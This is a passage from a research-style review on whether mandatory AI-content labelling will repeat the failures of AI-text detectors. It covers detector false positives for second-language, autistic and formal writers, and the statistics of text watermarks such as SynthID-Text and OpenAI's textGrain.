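5. Therefore, the record supports neither side as usually told.

*A flag is not a verdict* makes the historical claim most fully. It describes the 2023 finding of heavy bias as "still the version most people carry" and contrasts it with a 2026 study of longer papers, in which the human-written samples came from graduate students who were not native English speakers. According to the paper, the newer study corrects the old story "in both directions at once", which is a more cautious claim than saying the problem has gone away.

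Pangram, which sells a detector, goes much further. The company advertises 99.98% accuracy and argues that advanced detectors do not need watermarks, since they can flag unwatermarked text from open-source models. Pangram gains if universities believe this, but the argument is worth taking seriously because it concerns a weak point in the case for marking. If software can identify AI text from its style with very few errors, teachers can assess unmarked text without relying on bad guesses.

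HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* partly supports this answer. It rejects the idea that detection never works and says there is "no universal accuracy figure", because false positive rates vary so much with the tool, the sample and the settings. But it also says the rates are highest for students who learned English later, which contradicts the second premise. None of these three sources concludes that the detectors' record is useless as a guide to labelling laws, so that conclusion is a reconstruction.

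Its logic holds for arguments about software but is weaker for arguments about institutions. Better detectors in 2026 do not change how universities treated students in 2023, and that treatment is evidence of how universities tend to act. Hijazi, who grants that today's detectors are better, gives a recent example from outside the classroom. The AI conference NeurIPS allowed AI only for copy-editing in its 2026 track for position papers. It screened every submission with Pangram and rejected 178 before peer review, reportedly with no standard way to appeal. The flags may have been mostly right, but the organisers still acted on a score, much as critics say universities do.

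Whether a detector is accurate also depends on what its user wants to know. akesha reports writing all but one paragraph of an article and having Claude correct the grammar of the rest, after which Pangram rated the article 0% human-written. Someone who wants to know whether AI was involved in the text might call that a success, but someone who wants to know who wrote it would call it a serious error.

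### Which answers fit together

A person can accept both the prediction that labelling will repeat the detectors' failure and the proposal to limit what a label may be used to prove. The prediction assumes that universities keep their present procedures, which the proposal would change. Someone who accepts both thinks labelling is dangerous without those limits but tolerable with them, which is roughly the view of akesha and Hijazi.

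Someone can also believe that watermarks are technically superior to detectors and still accept limits on their use. Anthropic holds that they are superior but acknowledges that a watermark proves little about authorship.

The sharper disagreement is between those who expect labelling to repeat the detectors' failures and those who think marking content at the source would avoid them. Both could be partly right. Watermark checks could flag far fewer students who never used AI, as supporters of marking expect, while universities still misread correct results about students who were allowed to use it, as the pessimists expect. But nobody can accept both conclusions as stated, because they rest on different explanations of what went wrong with detectors.

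The claim that the record is out of date fits best with limits on use, since Earp and colleagues' argument is compatible with a perfect detector. It is harder to reconcile with the case for marking. Someone who thinks current detectors are excellent can still support watermarks, for instance as a second, independent source of evidence, but can no longer justify them by citing the failure of detectors.

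### Five points in dispute

Most of the disagreement is about five points. The first two are mainly factual, and the other three also involve judgements about fairness and responsibility.

1. **The accuracy of current detectors, and whom they wrongly flag.** The claim that the record is out of date depends on this directly. So does the part of the case for marking that treats detectors as a poor alternative.

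2. **How often a watermark check is wrong.** Supporters of marking need false positives to be rare in practice as well as in theory, including when someone tries to forge a watermark.

3. **Whether multilingual writers would again bear more of the burden.** The factual part is how often they submit text that AI has translated or reworded, and how readily a check finds the watermark in it. Räz raises the possibility that groups who favour more predictable text would escape detection more often, which would be unequal treatment of another kind. The parties also disagree about whether a correct flag on permitted help wrongs a student whom the university later clears.

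4. **What the absence of a mark or label shows.** If people who want to hide AI use can easily remove a watermark, the checks will fall mainly on those who made no attempt to. Whether a rule with that effect is still worth having is partly a question of value.

5. **How a person can challenge a wrong finding.** Limits on use protect students only if a student can learn the basis of a result and answer it. Räz fears that secret watermarks would give private companies the power to decide who wrote a text, and the parties differ on whether a university may ever punish a student on evidence that only the provider can examine.

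## How accurate AI-text detectors are, and whom they wrongly flag

The belief that detectors are biased against second-language writers comes from one 2023 experiment. Many current detectors work differently from those it tested, so whether the bias persists depends partly on what a detector measures.

### How detectors score a text

The simplest detectors measure perplexity. A language model calculates how probable each word in the text is, given the words before it. If *n* words have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is the *n*th root of 1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ). A low value means the wording was easy to predict. Chatbot text usually has a low value, because chatbots mostly pick words that language models rate as likely.

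Suppose a person wrote both "Pollution is a very big problem" and "Pollution seeps into every last lung". To use made-up numbers, a model might give the five words after "Pollution" in the plain sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. These multiply to 0.0005, and the fifth root of 1/0.0005 is about 4.6. This is the sentence's perplexity, and it means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four or five equally likely words. For the colourful sentence, the probabilities might be 0.001, 0.5, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, which give a perplexity of about 46. A detector that flagged everything with a perplexity below 20 would wrongly flag the plain sentence and pass the colourful one, although real detectors average over many more words.

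People writing in a second language have more reason to write plainly, because they know fewer words and a common phrase is less likely to be wrong. Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, studied manuscripts by one second-language academic whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. Besides low perplexity, they tested for stock phrases, a narrow vocabulary, an even level of formality and little variation between sentences. Their simulated detectors flagged 38% or 62% of the manuscripts, depending on the rule. They did not run a commercial tool, so the results illustrate how these features can lead to false positives but do not show how often they do.

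A learner's limited vocabulary lowers perplexity, but grammatical errors raise it, because "Pollution are very big problem" is harder to predict than the correct sentence. Which effect is larger depends on the learner and, as later research found, on the language.

Perplexity also does not account for how predictable human writing is. A lab report, for example, is predictable whoever writes it. An ideal test would divide the probability that an AI system would produce the text by the probability that a person would. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) points out that perplexity is only a rough substitute for the first probability and leaves out the second. Detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars partly make up for this by comparing the text's probability with a baseline.

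Other detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company trained one. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and had language models write counterparts to some of them. After training a first version, they ran it on more of the human documents, generated AI counterparts for those it wrongly flagged, added both to the training set, and trained it again. The developers don't specify which features the network uses, so it may still rely on predictability without calculating perplexity.

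### The 2023 experiment

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports a test of seven detectors on two sets of essays. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one, so an instructor who kept trying tools until one gave a positive result would have found a reason to suspect nearly every writer.

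The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. To test whether vocabulary was the cause, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. They also asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

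The rewriting test on the TOEFL essays is more convincing than the one on the American essays. ChatGPT had reworded the essays in both tests, so a detector that flagged a simplified American essay was not clearly wrong. But detectors became less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had edited them, which is the reverse of what should happen. This is good evidence that the scores depended on vocabulary.

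The comparison between TOEFL candidates and American 13-year-olds is weaker. The two groups differ in age, task and subject as well as first language, so language may not explain the whole gap. Liang and colleagues described their work as a pilot study with small samples, and most of the detectors they tested relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They declared no conflict of interest and received funding from US government agencies and foundations.

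The study that supplied most of the evidence for treating detectors as a warning about mandatory labelling advised strongly against using detectors in education. It also suggested watermarking as one possible replacement, and EU law now promotes that kind of technology.

### Rebuttals and tests of commercial tools

Contrary evidence comes from the Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE graduate admissions test. *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found no bias against non-native speakers in a large sample of GRE essays. However, the researchers tested detectors they had built for that exam. Their result shows that an unbiased detector is possible when the task is known in advance, but it is weak evidence about the general-purpose products that universities buy.

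According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, replied that its false positive rate differs significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is plausible, because a short text gives a detector fewer words to average over, but outsiders have had difficulty checking it. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin declined to make its service available for the magazine's tests.

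Responding to the finding, Pangram's developers, Emi and Spero, report that their detector flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, which they had kept out of its training data. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by American school pupils learning English, and about five of 5,600 essays (0.09%) by students at Asian universities. They found that GPTZero, a competitor, still flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays after an update in 2023. If these results hold generally, they answer most of the original complaint, but they come from the company that sells the detector.

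Independent researchers have confirmed that the leading commercial tools rarely flag human writing, although they mostly tested genres other than student essays. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, audited Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector. Their sample contained 1,992 excerpts, according to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026). The open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of the human text, while Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*.

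Jabarian and Imas also found that, of the tools they tested, only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without sacrificing accuracy. Two University of Chicago programmes and Google Cloud's research programme funded the work, and they declared no conflicts of interest. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the university's BFI, breaks the false positives down by six genres: blogs, news, novels, CVs, restaurant reviews and Amazon product reviews. None of these is coursework, and the categories don't separate writers by first language.

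Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three commercial tools in 2026 on blog posts, fiction and scientific writing. The test included 495 human passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller check of 200 human texts, including research abstracts, news articles and Reddit posts, with no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also reports none from either tool on academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

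| Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 TOEFL essays (Emi and Spero, who sell Pangram) | 0% | 7.7% | Not reported here |
| 495 passages from blogs, fiction and science (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| 200 texts from several genres (*Synthetic Sources?*) | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Abstracts from 2013 to 2015 (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*) | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

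A detector can make no mistakes on a sample of human texts even if it sometimes flags such texts wrongly. One that wrongly flagged 1.5% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a sample of 200. The corresponding rate is 0.6% for a sample of 495 and about 3% for the 91 TOEFL essays. HEPI cites another result with no false flags, on 160 genuine student assignments, which by the same calculation is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

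Differences this small matter when a university checks every paper. HEPI reports that Vanderbilt University had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software in a year. At the 1% false positive rate that Turnitin advertised, its AI detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them, and at 0.6%, about 450. Vanderbilt switched the detector off.

### Which writers detectors flag

The studies with the most information about writers have tested open detectors rather than the commercial tools that perform best. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, assembled 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by pupils still learning English. They ran 16 publicly available detectors on the essays and estimated how much the writer's gender, race, English-learner status and economic background affected each detector's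 errors, after controlling for the essay's length and perplexity. They treated an effect as meaningful if it was statistically significant and accounted for at least 5% of their statistical model's prediction.

Only 12 of the 64 effects met that standard, and they pointed in different directions. The most consistent pattern was that most systems were more likely to flag essays by learners of English. This effect was usually small, but it was meaningful in four of the 16 systems. One version of the detector DeTeCtive scored learners' essays 0.18 higher on average than other essays. For Desklib, the most accurate system in the study, the difference was 0.001.

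Controlling for perplexity could have hidden some of the bias. If a detector flags learners because their wording is predictable, removing the effect of predictability will understate the harm to them. The unadjusted differences in average score avoid this problem, and they were below 0.05 in 13 of the 16 systems, so the finding of a small effect in most systems does not depend on that adjustment.

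When the researchers divided the pupils into smaller groups, seven systems were significantly more likely to flag non-White learners, compared with one system for White learners. This contrast may partly reflect sample size, because the study had 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, which made a small difference easier to detect in the larger group. Most of the systems were more likely to flag pupils who were better off, so economic disadvantage does not simply explain the results.

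The more accurate systems tended to show less bias (correlation −0.49), which Stowe (2026), in *Is AI Text Detection Biased?*, calls an encouraging trend but not a guarantee. Stowe and colleagues work for Pindrop, which sells detection of fake voices and video, and Stowe's article also promotes the company's products. However, the finding that many detectors treat learners unequally does not obviously help sell detection.

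Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) cover more kinds of writer in *BAID*. They collected 208,166 human-written documents, generated an AI counterpart for each, and divided them into 41 groups by characteristics such as dialect, disability, age and political leaning. They tested four open detectors and found that performance differed between groups. Basu, Zhang and Raheja all work for Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly.

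Basu and colleagues' figures are hard to interpret. They report that Desklib had a recall of 0.77 on learners' essays and 0.85 on other pupils' essays. If recall means the share of human essays that the detector correctly passed, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of the learners' essays and 15% of the others. The researchers say they evaluated only human texts, which supports this reading. But they also report precision and explain it as reliability in identifying AI text, which would make no sense if the sample contained none. Desklib seems to have wrongly flagged learners' essays more often, but how much more often is less clear.

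Stowe and colleagues ran Desklib on essays from the same American collection and found almost no gap. This may be because they chose a threshold using 1,000 essays of the same kind as those they tested, whereas Basu and colleagues kept the detector's default. A university that leaves a detector on its default threshold may therefore see more unequal results than a laboratory that has adjusted it.

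Comparing groups of writers always leaves some doubt about whether language caused the difference. *Style as a Confound* reduced that doubt by running 13 open detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, before and after a native-speaking editor corrected each one. The two versions of each document had the same author and content and differed only in their English.

On documents from before ChatGPT, professional editing lowered the false positive rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. But it raised the rate from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT and from 19.9% to 27.3% for a detector called LastDE+. These increases suggest that detectors do not simply penalise non-native English. Binoculars wrongly flagged almost nothing before or after editing. Depending on the detector, an author who paid for editing to avoid suspicion might therefore have increased it.

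The documents came from Wordvice, which sells the editing and employs one of the researchers. The researchers also converted every detector's output to a common scale and applied one threshold of 0.5, so some of the rates near 100% for the simplest detectors may reflect an unsuitable threshold. The threshold does not explain why the same edits moved different detectors' scores in opposite directions.

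Chambers and Kelley studied autistic writers, another group that reports frequent false accusations. They compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums, using a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for GPT-2 text. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After they discarded the shorter posts and cut the rest to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. These gaps were statistically significant but small, and the forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic. The study gives a reason to test current detectors on autistic writers, but the detector it used is too old to show whether current ones have the same bias.

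### Whether a detector can be both fair and accurate

Smirnov offers a theory of why some unfairness might persist as detectors improve. It is based on *typicality*, which is how ordinary and predictable a text is according to a language model's internal representation of it. A model already orders texts by typicality before anyone trains it as a detector. Training mostly amplifies this ordering, and whatever else the detector learns tends to work only on the AI systems in its training data. A detector therefore recognises text from an unfamiliar AI system mainly by its typicality, and the same signal makes it flag careful, formal human prose, which is also highly typical.

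Several experiments support the link. Smirnov measured how well detectors separated human text from the output of unfamiliar AI systems, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fully trained detector scored 0.831. A simple classifier using an untrained model's representation scored 0.752, about three-quarters of the trained detector's gain over chance. When set to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar systems, one detector wrongly flagged 69% of formal essays by native speakers. None of the six kinds of correction Smirnov tried removed the excess flags while preserving performance on new systems.

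On this account, fluent native writers of formal English are most at risk. Smirnov found that detectors could separate second-language essays from AI text fairly well, but that correcting the grammar in a second-language essay raised its AI score by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as it did for fluent native writing. Learners may be more likely to be wrongly flagged as their English improves, because they stop making errors before their prose becomes distinctive.

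*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared 450 essays by foreigners learning Czech with 450 by native schoolchildren. The learners' essays were less predictable, with an average entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of 3.48 against 3.19. The researchers attribute this to grammatical errors, which are easy to make in a language with so many word endings. More advanced learners wrote more predictable essays than less advanced ones.

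The researchers found no consistent bias against learners in three detectors. The commercial tool Plagramme flagged 2% of a sample of the learners' essays and 1% of the native children's, which was not a significant difference. The other two detectors, which the researchers built themselves, made many more errors but did not consistently favour native writers. Czech and EU public bodies funded the work, and Plagramme provided access to a service that is not normally public.

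These results fit the part of Smirnov's theory that links false positives to typical prose rather than to being a foreigner, as do the researchers' results for Czech thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. The abstracts were among the most predictable human texts in the study, and the two home-made detectors flagged 80% and 66% of them, although a later adjustment reduced the second figure to 35%. Plagramme flagged only 4%, so a detector can evidently handle formal prose much better than one would expect from the theory's starkest examples.

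The same study ran Plagramme on Liang and colleagues' original English essays. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate was well below the 2023 average of 61%, but a gap between the groups remained. An essay's entropy had almost no correlation with its score, which suggests that something other than perplexity caused the gap. These results fit poorly with both Liang and colleagues' explanation and Smirnov's view that second-language essays are easier to protect.

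Smirnov's possible explanation for the weak correlation is that perplexity from an outside model is a poor measure of typicality, which in this theory is a property of the detector's internal representation. When Smirnov matched human and AI texts on outside perplexity, the detector's performance on unfamiliar systems barely fell, from 0.85 to 0.83. Matching them on internal typicality reduced it to 0.58, close to chance. But researchers cannot inspect the internal representation of a closed product such as Plagramme, so this explanation makes the theory hard to test on the tools that universities buy.

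Plagramme's results give some support to the proposed trade-off. It caught 99% of Czech texts from one of OpenAI's models but only 65% of those from Meta's Llama. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that it was not trained on Llama's output. Smirnov would predict much the same pattern, with a low false positive rate accompanied by poor detection of an unfamiliar model.

Pangram is the main counterexample. In 2024, Emi and Spero reported the company's own finding that, with the threshold set to allow a 1% false positive rate, Pangram caught at least 99.6% of the text from seven open models that were absent from its training data. Smirnov might reply that these models resembled the ones in the training data. But Smirnov also allows one exception, for a detector trained on many examples of the formal human writing it would otherwise flag. Pangram is trained in a similar way on a large scale.

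Fairness therefore conflicts with accuracy in detectors that depend mainly on typicality, but nobody has shown that every detector must depend on it. Smirnov's mathematical result also assumes that a detector's decisions about human text depend on typicality alone. The more practical danger is that a detector works well on the kinds of writing its developers collected and badly on others, and a university may not know which kinds the developers collected.

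### Why no single error rate holds

The 2023 average of 61% does not describe the leading commercial detectors on long English texts. Part of the older record still applies, however, because the gap between second-language and native writers remained in Plagramme and in many open detectors. Error rates vary with the tool, the length and genre of the text, and the group of writers, so a rate from one setting may not apply in another.

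Even good detectors are less accurate on short passages. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that all three commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's audit lost accuracy on passages under 50 words. Bloomberg reports that Turnitin gave a false positive rate of 4% for individual sentences, compared with the 1% it advertised for whole papers. An instructor who examines highlighted sentences therefore faces a different risk of error from one who looks only at the overall score.

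Results for English text do not necessarily carry over to other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports false positive rates of 8% for Originality.ai and 38% for ZeroGPT, both commercial tools.

The false positive rate can also depend on which verdicts a university treats as signs of AI use. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both detectors had very low false positive rates on real application essays from before ChatGPT when the researchers counted only "AI" verdicts. The rates rose when they also counted "mixed" verdicts, and Pangram's rose sharply. A university that investigates every "mixed" result therefore cannot rely on an error rate based only on "AI" verdicts.

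Detectors can also flag human writing that AI has lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that after AI refined the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%. As with akesha's article, whether these flags count as errors depends on what the user wants to know. Both detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts that had been put through software designed to disguise them. A student who openly used AI for permitted polishing could thus be at greater risk of being flagged than one who disguised a machine-written essay.

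Good detectors can also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, of which Pangram had labelled 500 as AI-generated and 500 as human. The tools disagreed on 118, even when GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts were counted as AI. In 108 of those, Pangram's verdict was AI and GPTZero's was human. Nobody knew the true origin of the articles, so the comparison cannot show which tool was right, but it does show that a writer's chance of being flagged depended on which tool the reader used.

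Details unrelated to authorship can also change a detector's result. Kirichenko found that removing the emphasis markers from a Russian text, without changing any words, turned a confident "machine" verdict into a "human" one. In the Czech study, one of the study's own detectors performed much better on essays by native-speaking children than on essays by learners. The researchers traced the difference to an invisible spacing character in the children's files. When they replaced it with an ordinary space, the detector's accuracy on the children's essays fell from 72% to 42%, and the apparent bias against learners disappeared.

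A published error rate is therefore only a starting point. To find out how often a detector would wrongly flag its own students, a university would have to test the detector on essays that a similar mix of students wrote before ChatGPT or under supervision. The test would have to use the same setting and text length that the university intends to use.

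## How often a watermark check is wrong

Researchers can find an AI-text detector's false positive rate only by running it on human writing, and the rate changes with the kind of writing. A watermark check looks for a pattern that the provider planted, so the provider can calculate in advance how often that pattern would appear by chance. This is the best technical reason to treat watermarks differently from detectors. But the calculation holds only under certain conditions, and even a very low rate per passage can produce many wrong flags when a university checks everything its students submit.

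### Counting green words

The green and red word lists that Räz describes come from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues. Räz's simplest scheme bans red words, but the paper's main method only makes green words more likely. The software uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary, then gives every green word a bonus before the model picks a word at random as usual. Someone with the key can later check a text by recreating the splits and counting the green words, without access to the model.

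Suppose the bonus multiplies a green word's odds by seven. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to about 88%. The bonus has little effect when one word is nearly certain. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*", the model might give "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9%. Even if that word is red and every alternative is green, the chance of an alternative rises only from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

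Someone writing without the model uses green words about half the time. In 200 words, the average count is 100, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. A text with 129 green words is 29 above the average, so its score is 29 / 7.1, or about 4.1. Text written without the model scores above 4 by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

If the provider flags only texts that score above 4, the detection rate depends on how green the marked text is and how long it is. These figures follow from the same arithmetic:

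| Green share of marked text | Words checked | Average score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 70% | 200 | 5.7 | 96% |
| 60% | 200 | 2.8 | 11% |
| 60% | 800 | 5.7 | 95% |

The false positive rate is at most about 3 in 100,000 in every row. At a fixed threshold, a weaker watermark or a shorter text makes the check miss more watermarked text, but it does not make the check wrongly flag more unwatermarked text. The average score grows with the square root of the text's length, so a watermark half as strong needs four times as many words to reach the same average score.

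### How SynthID-Text and textGrain differ

The green-list method changes how often the model uses each word. Most watermarks that companies now use avoid this by leaving the model's probabilities alone and replacing only the random numbers used to choose between words. The French AI company Mistral, which published its own watermark on 2 December 2026, calls this approach "distortion-free" in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed such a scheme in 2022 while working at OpenAI, and in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* he traces both SynthID and Claude's watermark back to it.

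SynthID-Text chooses each word with a knockout tournament. The software first draws many candidates according to the model's usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. The key and the preceding words determine whether each word has a value of 0 or 1 in each round. The software compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher value, breaking ties at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next word.

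Averaged over all possible keys, the watermark picks each word as often as the unmarked model would. But with a particular key, the words it picks tend to have high values. Someone with that key can recalculate the values for a submitted essay and check their average, which is about one half in ordinary writing and higher in marked text. This is much like counting green words.

Letting the key decide reduces the variety of the model's replies. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so a user who repeats a prompt may get the same reply. OpenAI designed textGrain to limit this effect. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained the idea to 樊 (2026) for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper. Suppose a model completing "The weather today is very ..." is equally likely to pick "warm" or "cold". Half of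 the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but anyone who knows the key in use knows which word it favours.

The model's choice is still partly random here, because it picks the other word 30% of the time. Entropy measures this randomness. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of one bit, and a 70–30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example removes about 12% of the entropy. textGrain limits this loss. Raising the limit makes the watermark easier to detect but leaves less variety in the model's word choices.

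In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) worked out mathematically how textGrain's design weakens detection in very long texts where most words are almost entirely predictable. Let *n* be the number of words and Δ the probability that the next word is not the one the model rates most likely. In unedited text, textGrain's signal disappears once Δ shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, but the signal of Aaronson's scheme lasts until Δ shrinks faster than 1/*n*. For 10,000 words, 1/√*n* is 1% and 1/*n* is 0.01%, though these figures illustrate the difference in scale and are not exact cut-offs.

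Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a scheme that uses just as much entropy as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the budget itself does not cause textGrain's loss of detectability. Their result concerns missed watermarks and does not mean that textGrain flags more human writing.

### Why the false positive rate can be set in advance

As in Räz's scheme, the odds of a chance match can be calculated without knowing the writer's habits. If a student who has never used a chatbot writes "Pollution is a very big problem", each word has the same one-in-two chance of being green as in "Pollution seeps into every last lung". The plainer sentence's low perplexity could lead a detector to flag it, but doesn't affect the watermark check.

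textGrain's check uses a different sum, but the provider can calculate its distribution too. For each word, the check finds a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the key, and in unmarked text every value in that range is equally likely. It converts each number *Y* to −log(1 − *Y*) and adds up the results. In unmarked text, each result averages 1, so 200 tokens produce a total of about 200. The total exceeds 234 about 1% of the time and 247 about 0.1% of the time. OpenAI can therefore choose a false positive rate and look up the threshold that goes with it.

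A user can also cap the false positives of an AI-text detector, as in the BFI working paper, but that cap is based on a sample of human texts and may not hold for other kinds of writing. A watermark's threshold is based on how the software generates its random numbers, so setting it requires no sample of human writing.

### When the calculation fails

The calculation treats every word as a new coin toss, but repeated phrases break that assumption. When a phrase recurs, its words get the same colours because the key and the preceding words are the same. Suppose a 200-word lab report contains one 20-word sentence five times. If most of that sentence happens to be green, each repetition adds to the surplus. The chance of reaching 129 green words by luck rises from about 3 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. A well-designed check avoids this by counting each combination of words only once. For textGrain,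 Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee state the corresponding assumption that the software makes its keyed random draws independently at every step.

Repetition across essays causes a different problem. The false positive rate is an average over all possible keys, but a provider uses a particular key. A stock phrase that is mostly green under that key is mostly green for everyone who writes it. If a laboratory course gives 30 students the same wording for their methods section, the check could flag many of them together or none at all, even if the average rate over many keys is correct. An instructor who saw ten flags in one class might treat them as independent evidence of cheating by ten students, when they all came from one shared paragraph.

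An essay written by a person can also contain a real watermark if it quotes a chatbot. A student writing a 1,000-word essay about chatbots might quote 200 words from ChatGPT, with quotation marks and a reference. If 70% of the quoted words and half of the student's own are green, the essay will contain about 540 green words, compared with the 500 expected by chance. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the check is more likely than not to flag the whole essay. With a threshold of 4 standard deviations, the chance is about 7%.

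In that case the instructor can see the quotation marks and run the check again without the quotation. The mistake is harder to catch when neither person knows that the source was AI-generated. A newspaper article that an editor has reviewed may carry a watermark without a label, so a student could quote it at length in good faith. The resulting flag is correct if the question is whether the submission contains watermarked text, but it is a false positive if it is taken as evidence that AI wrote the student's own words.

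Providers may be tempted to lower the threshold for short passages to raise the detection rate. A 50-word answer needs at least 40 green words to score above 4, and marked text that averages 70% green reaches that only 8% of the time. With a threshold of 2, or 33 green words, the check would catch 78% of marked answers but also wrongly flag about 1.6% of unmarked ones.

Searching a long essay for a watermarked stretch also raises the false positive rate. If the software tests ten separate stretches, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one is nearly 10%. The provider can correct for this with a stricter threshold for each stretch, but the software will then miss more watermarked text.

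People can also plant a provider's watermark in text that its model did not write. Researchers at ETH Zürich succeeded in doing this about 80% of the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024).

A false positive rate calculated mathematically counts only text that matches the watermark by chance. It leaves out wrong flags caused by quotation, forgery and faulty software, which make up a larger share of all wrong flags as the threshold gets stricter. If chance causes one wrong flag in a million checks, even a rare programming mistake could cause more.

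### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI published test results for textGrain on 5 October 2026. All of them use a threshold intended to give a false positive rate of 1%, and 樊 reports the detection rates:

| Text | Length | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 200 tokens | About 80% |
| Psychology | 400 tokens | About 95% |
| Editing test, before any changes | 400 tokens | 92% |
| Editing test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 400 tokens | 66% |
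| Editing test, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 400 tokens | 17% |

The check missed about one in five unedited, watermarked psychology passages at 200 tokens, the Code's minimum length for marking free-form text. Rijo reports that detection was "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

Replacing a quarter of the words removes more than a quarter of the evidence for a watermark, because the random numbers for each word depend on the words before it. If they depend on the two preceding words, for example, changing one word spoils the evidence from up to three. Replacing 10% of the words would then leave about 73% of the evidence (0.9³), and replacing 25% would leave about 42% (0.75³). A rough calculation on this basis, starting from OpenAI's 92% detection rate, predicts rates of about 65% and 23%. OpenAI measured 66% and 17%, so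 the steep fall is about what this kind of design would produce.

Rijo quotes OpenAI's warning that good results under ideal conditions do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use". Paraphrasing, translating or shortening a text can all hide the watermark. Li adds that settings tuned for English do not carry over directly to Chinese, because its vocabulary and statistics differ. The mathematics that limits false positives applies to any language, but a university that teaches in Chinese or Finnish may not get the detection rates OpenAI measured.

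It is hard to say whether another company's watermark would do better. OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison. Mistral reports that its own watermark detected 91–95% of 256-token outputs at a false positive target of 0.1%, ahead of both textGrain and SynthID-Text. Mistral compared them at settings that reduced the variety of the model's replies by a similar amount, which is fair because any of these methods can raise its detection rate by reducing variety. Still, each company found that its own method was at least as good as its rivals', and neither comparison shows how the products perform on coursework.

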